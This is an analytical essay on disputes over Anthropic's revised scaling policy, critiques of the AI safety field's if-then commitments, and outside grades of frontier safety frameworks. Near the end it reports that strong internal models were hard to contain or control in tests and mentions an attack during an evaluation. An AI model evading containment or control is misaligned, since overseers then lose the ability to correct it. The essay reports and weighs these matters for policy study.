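Anthropic's critics and its staff disagree about what the company gave up when it removed the pause from its policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. His main written evidence is an exchange reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

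Habryka compares this to a website whose operators assure a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages. A week later, they change the policy under a clause that lets them do so, and share the messages. The clause may make this permissible, but the user still has good reason to feel misled.

Hubinger replied that he had been explaining what limits the policy set, not whether Anthropic might later change them. Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what or who relied on it. Thomas said the early versions were badly unclear about what a commitment meant, but conceded that many employees, including himself, had made them sound much firmer than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement, although he thinks the exchange with Hubinger is a bad example of it.

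The policy's wording supports Habryka more for 2023 than for later years. Williams and Freund note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a rival was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. After that change, anyone who read the footnotes had fair warning that the pause depended on competitors, while people who relied on the original had much less.

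Habryka agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable". He objects that some people had relied on it, assuming that AI companies could keep their models safe from Chinese spies because Anthropic had committed to doing so. He thought this was unachievable, and employees dismissed his objections. If he is right, the plan gave outsiders a false idea of what was technically possible, as Clarke's fantasy documents do. But a commenter who had discussed AI security with funders and policy researchers had never heard any of them cite Anthropic's policy, so it may not have misled many people.

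Karnofsky thinks a framework has force because it is a public goal that leaders support. Employees who endanger the goal meet resistance, annoyed managers and perhaps a poor performance review, even without any threat of a pause. This implies that outsiders should judge a company by its work and its reports more than by the text of its policy. Habryka's argument implies that outsiders should predict a company's behaviour from its incentives, since the company can rewrite any promise that becomes too burdensome. thezvi adds that the prospect of public anger enforced the old promise. Karnofsky wants some resistance to changing a framework, but less than he met, because that resistance kept Anthropic working under a plan he considered harmful, even as it gave critics a reason to trust the promise.

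Chris Painter of METR raised the concern that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off alarms. In Vaughan's account, this is how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings.

Later events have tested two of the predictions. Karnofsky did not believe that any leading company would significantly slow AI development on its own because of such a policy. Astra's delay counts only partly against this, because OpenAI's threshold was not the only cause. thezvi promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost. Anthropic's November pause in releasing its most advanced models might qualify, but it is too recent to tell.

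None of these people is neutral. Hubinger and Thomas work for Anthropic, while Habryka wants it to stop building more powerful models and had long predicted that it would weaken its security promises. Most of the conversations Habryka describes were private, but Thomas's concession makes Habryka's general account credible.

### The charge against the wider safety field

Habryka also accuses safety researchers and funders outside the companies of sticking with if-then commitments for too long. He recalls that about three years earlier, they had to choose between pressing governments to slow AI directly and asking companies and officials to promise to slow down if tests later revealed a danger. Most chose to seek promises. METR and Apollo, another organisation that tests AI models, would provide the tests, while people inside companies and governments would work on the promises. Habryka guesses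 that around 60% of the field's talent and funding went into such plans, which he thinks produced neither clear tests nor binding promises.

If so, a whole field got locked into a plan, since people chose careers because of it. Some of those involved accept part of this criticism. One commenter wrote that Habryka's view of the policies had held up better than their own. Hubinger said people should now expect less from the policies, because their value had depended on governments turning them into regulation.

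Karnofsky disputed the history, saying that interest in testing models came before if-then commitments and that tests are useful without them. He thinks most people in AI safety worked on neither. He also saw even less political support for slowing AI immediately, so pushing for that might have achieved less. Another commenter said that METR and Apollo had substantially changed strategy at least a year earlier instead of staying locked into a plan.

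METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the organization had always aimed to find out how dangerous AI systems are and tell the world, but that she might once have put more emphasis on conditional promises. She thought only two or three of its employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs. A critic responded by listing 14 people at METR who had been involved in AI safety for years. The counts differ because Barnes left out people who had worked in grantmaking, policy or part-time research.

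Nobody in this argument had a proper count of jobs or grants. Habryka first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around its policy, but later withdrew that estimate and put the policy's share of the company's work at 15% to 20%. His claim that the promises came to nothing is also too strong, because companies have several times applied stronger safeguards when they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. The EU code also requires signatories to proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable, though they largely set the criteria themselves.

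It's harder to say whether the field would have done better by campaigning for an immediate slowdown. Habryka had favoured that course from the start. Barnes runs one of the organisations Habryka criticises, and Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, so all three were defending their own earlier choices.

### Grades from outside

Outside reviewers have less at stake than insiders but also less information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts read public documents and companies' survey answers, then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

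In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored only the text of 12 frameworks. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria come largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored governance, and two others checked the results for consistency.

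| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% | 22% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | 23% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | 22% |

The Index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text, for the same score of 2.28. The SaferAI scores are older and cover Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite. The two sets of scores are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks.

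Companies scored below these totals on the criteria most relevant to unlisted risks. OpenAI scored 63% for covering known dangers and Google DeepMind 43%, but no company scored above 10% for committing to look for new kinds of danger. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for explaining why they had left a danger out. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by borrowing from each other, but not in the search for new dangers, which none of their written frameworks covers well.

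One of the Index's reviewers similarly criticised companies' tests for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for the lack of any discussion of how companies choose risks. This only partly supports the neglect hypothesis, because SaferAI gives no credit for a search that the framework doesn't mention.

SaferAI's method also scores firm promises higher than phrases such as "we may consider". That makes sense if the main worry is that companies will evade their duties. But Karnofsky complained that firm promises had distorted good work, and a score that rewards firmness wouldn't reveal this. A company could raise its score by adding the kind of rigid commitment he regrets.

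The Index's reviewers object more to weakened promises than to rigid ones. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement. Williams and Freund also reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite at first, but became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and Roadmap. They still suggested that Anthropic could commit to more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

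The reviewers identified one important gap before it caused a scandal. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Index urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Axios covered the report on 7 July, the day before the main attack on Hugging Face began. That attack happened during an evaluation, which is not quite the internal use the reviewers had described, but they were right that OpenAI was paying too little attention to models before release. They could see this from public documents, without knowing about the warnings OpenAI's staff had received.

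The assessors have interests too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One panel member leads Encode, the group that criticised OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. It disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it was too generous.

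Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports could go deeper, because the reviewers would see confidential material. In February 2026, Karnofsky said that Anthropic had run a partial pilot covering one of its four threats, and that a review of its first full report was under way. He called such reviews experimental and high-stakes, since an unfair reviewer could damage the company with claims it couldn't answer without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, because many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the work. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should help new reviewing organisations get started, and that until then the company is largely assessing itself.

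### Employees' fears in November 2026

By late 2026, some employees were more worried than a reader of the frameworks would expect. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

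These employees would probably gain financially from successful releases, so their warnings go against their interests. The warnings are also evidence against a general loss of vigilance, though people who test a model every day would probably notice that it was hard to contain even without a framework. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

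Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.
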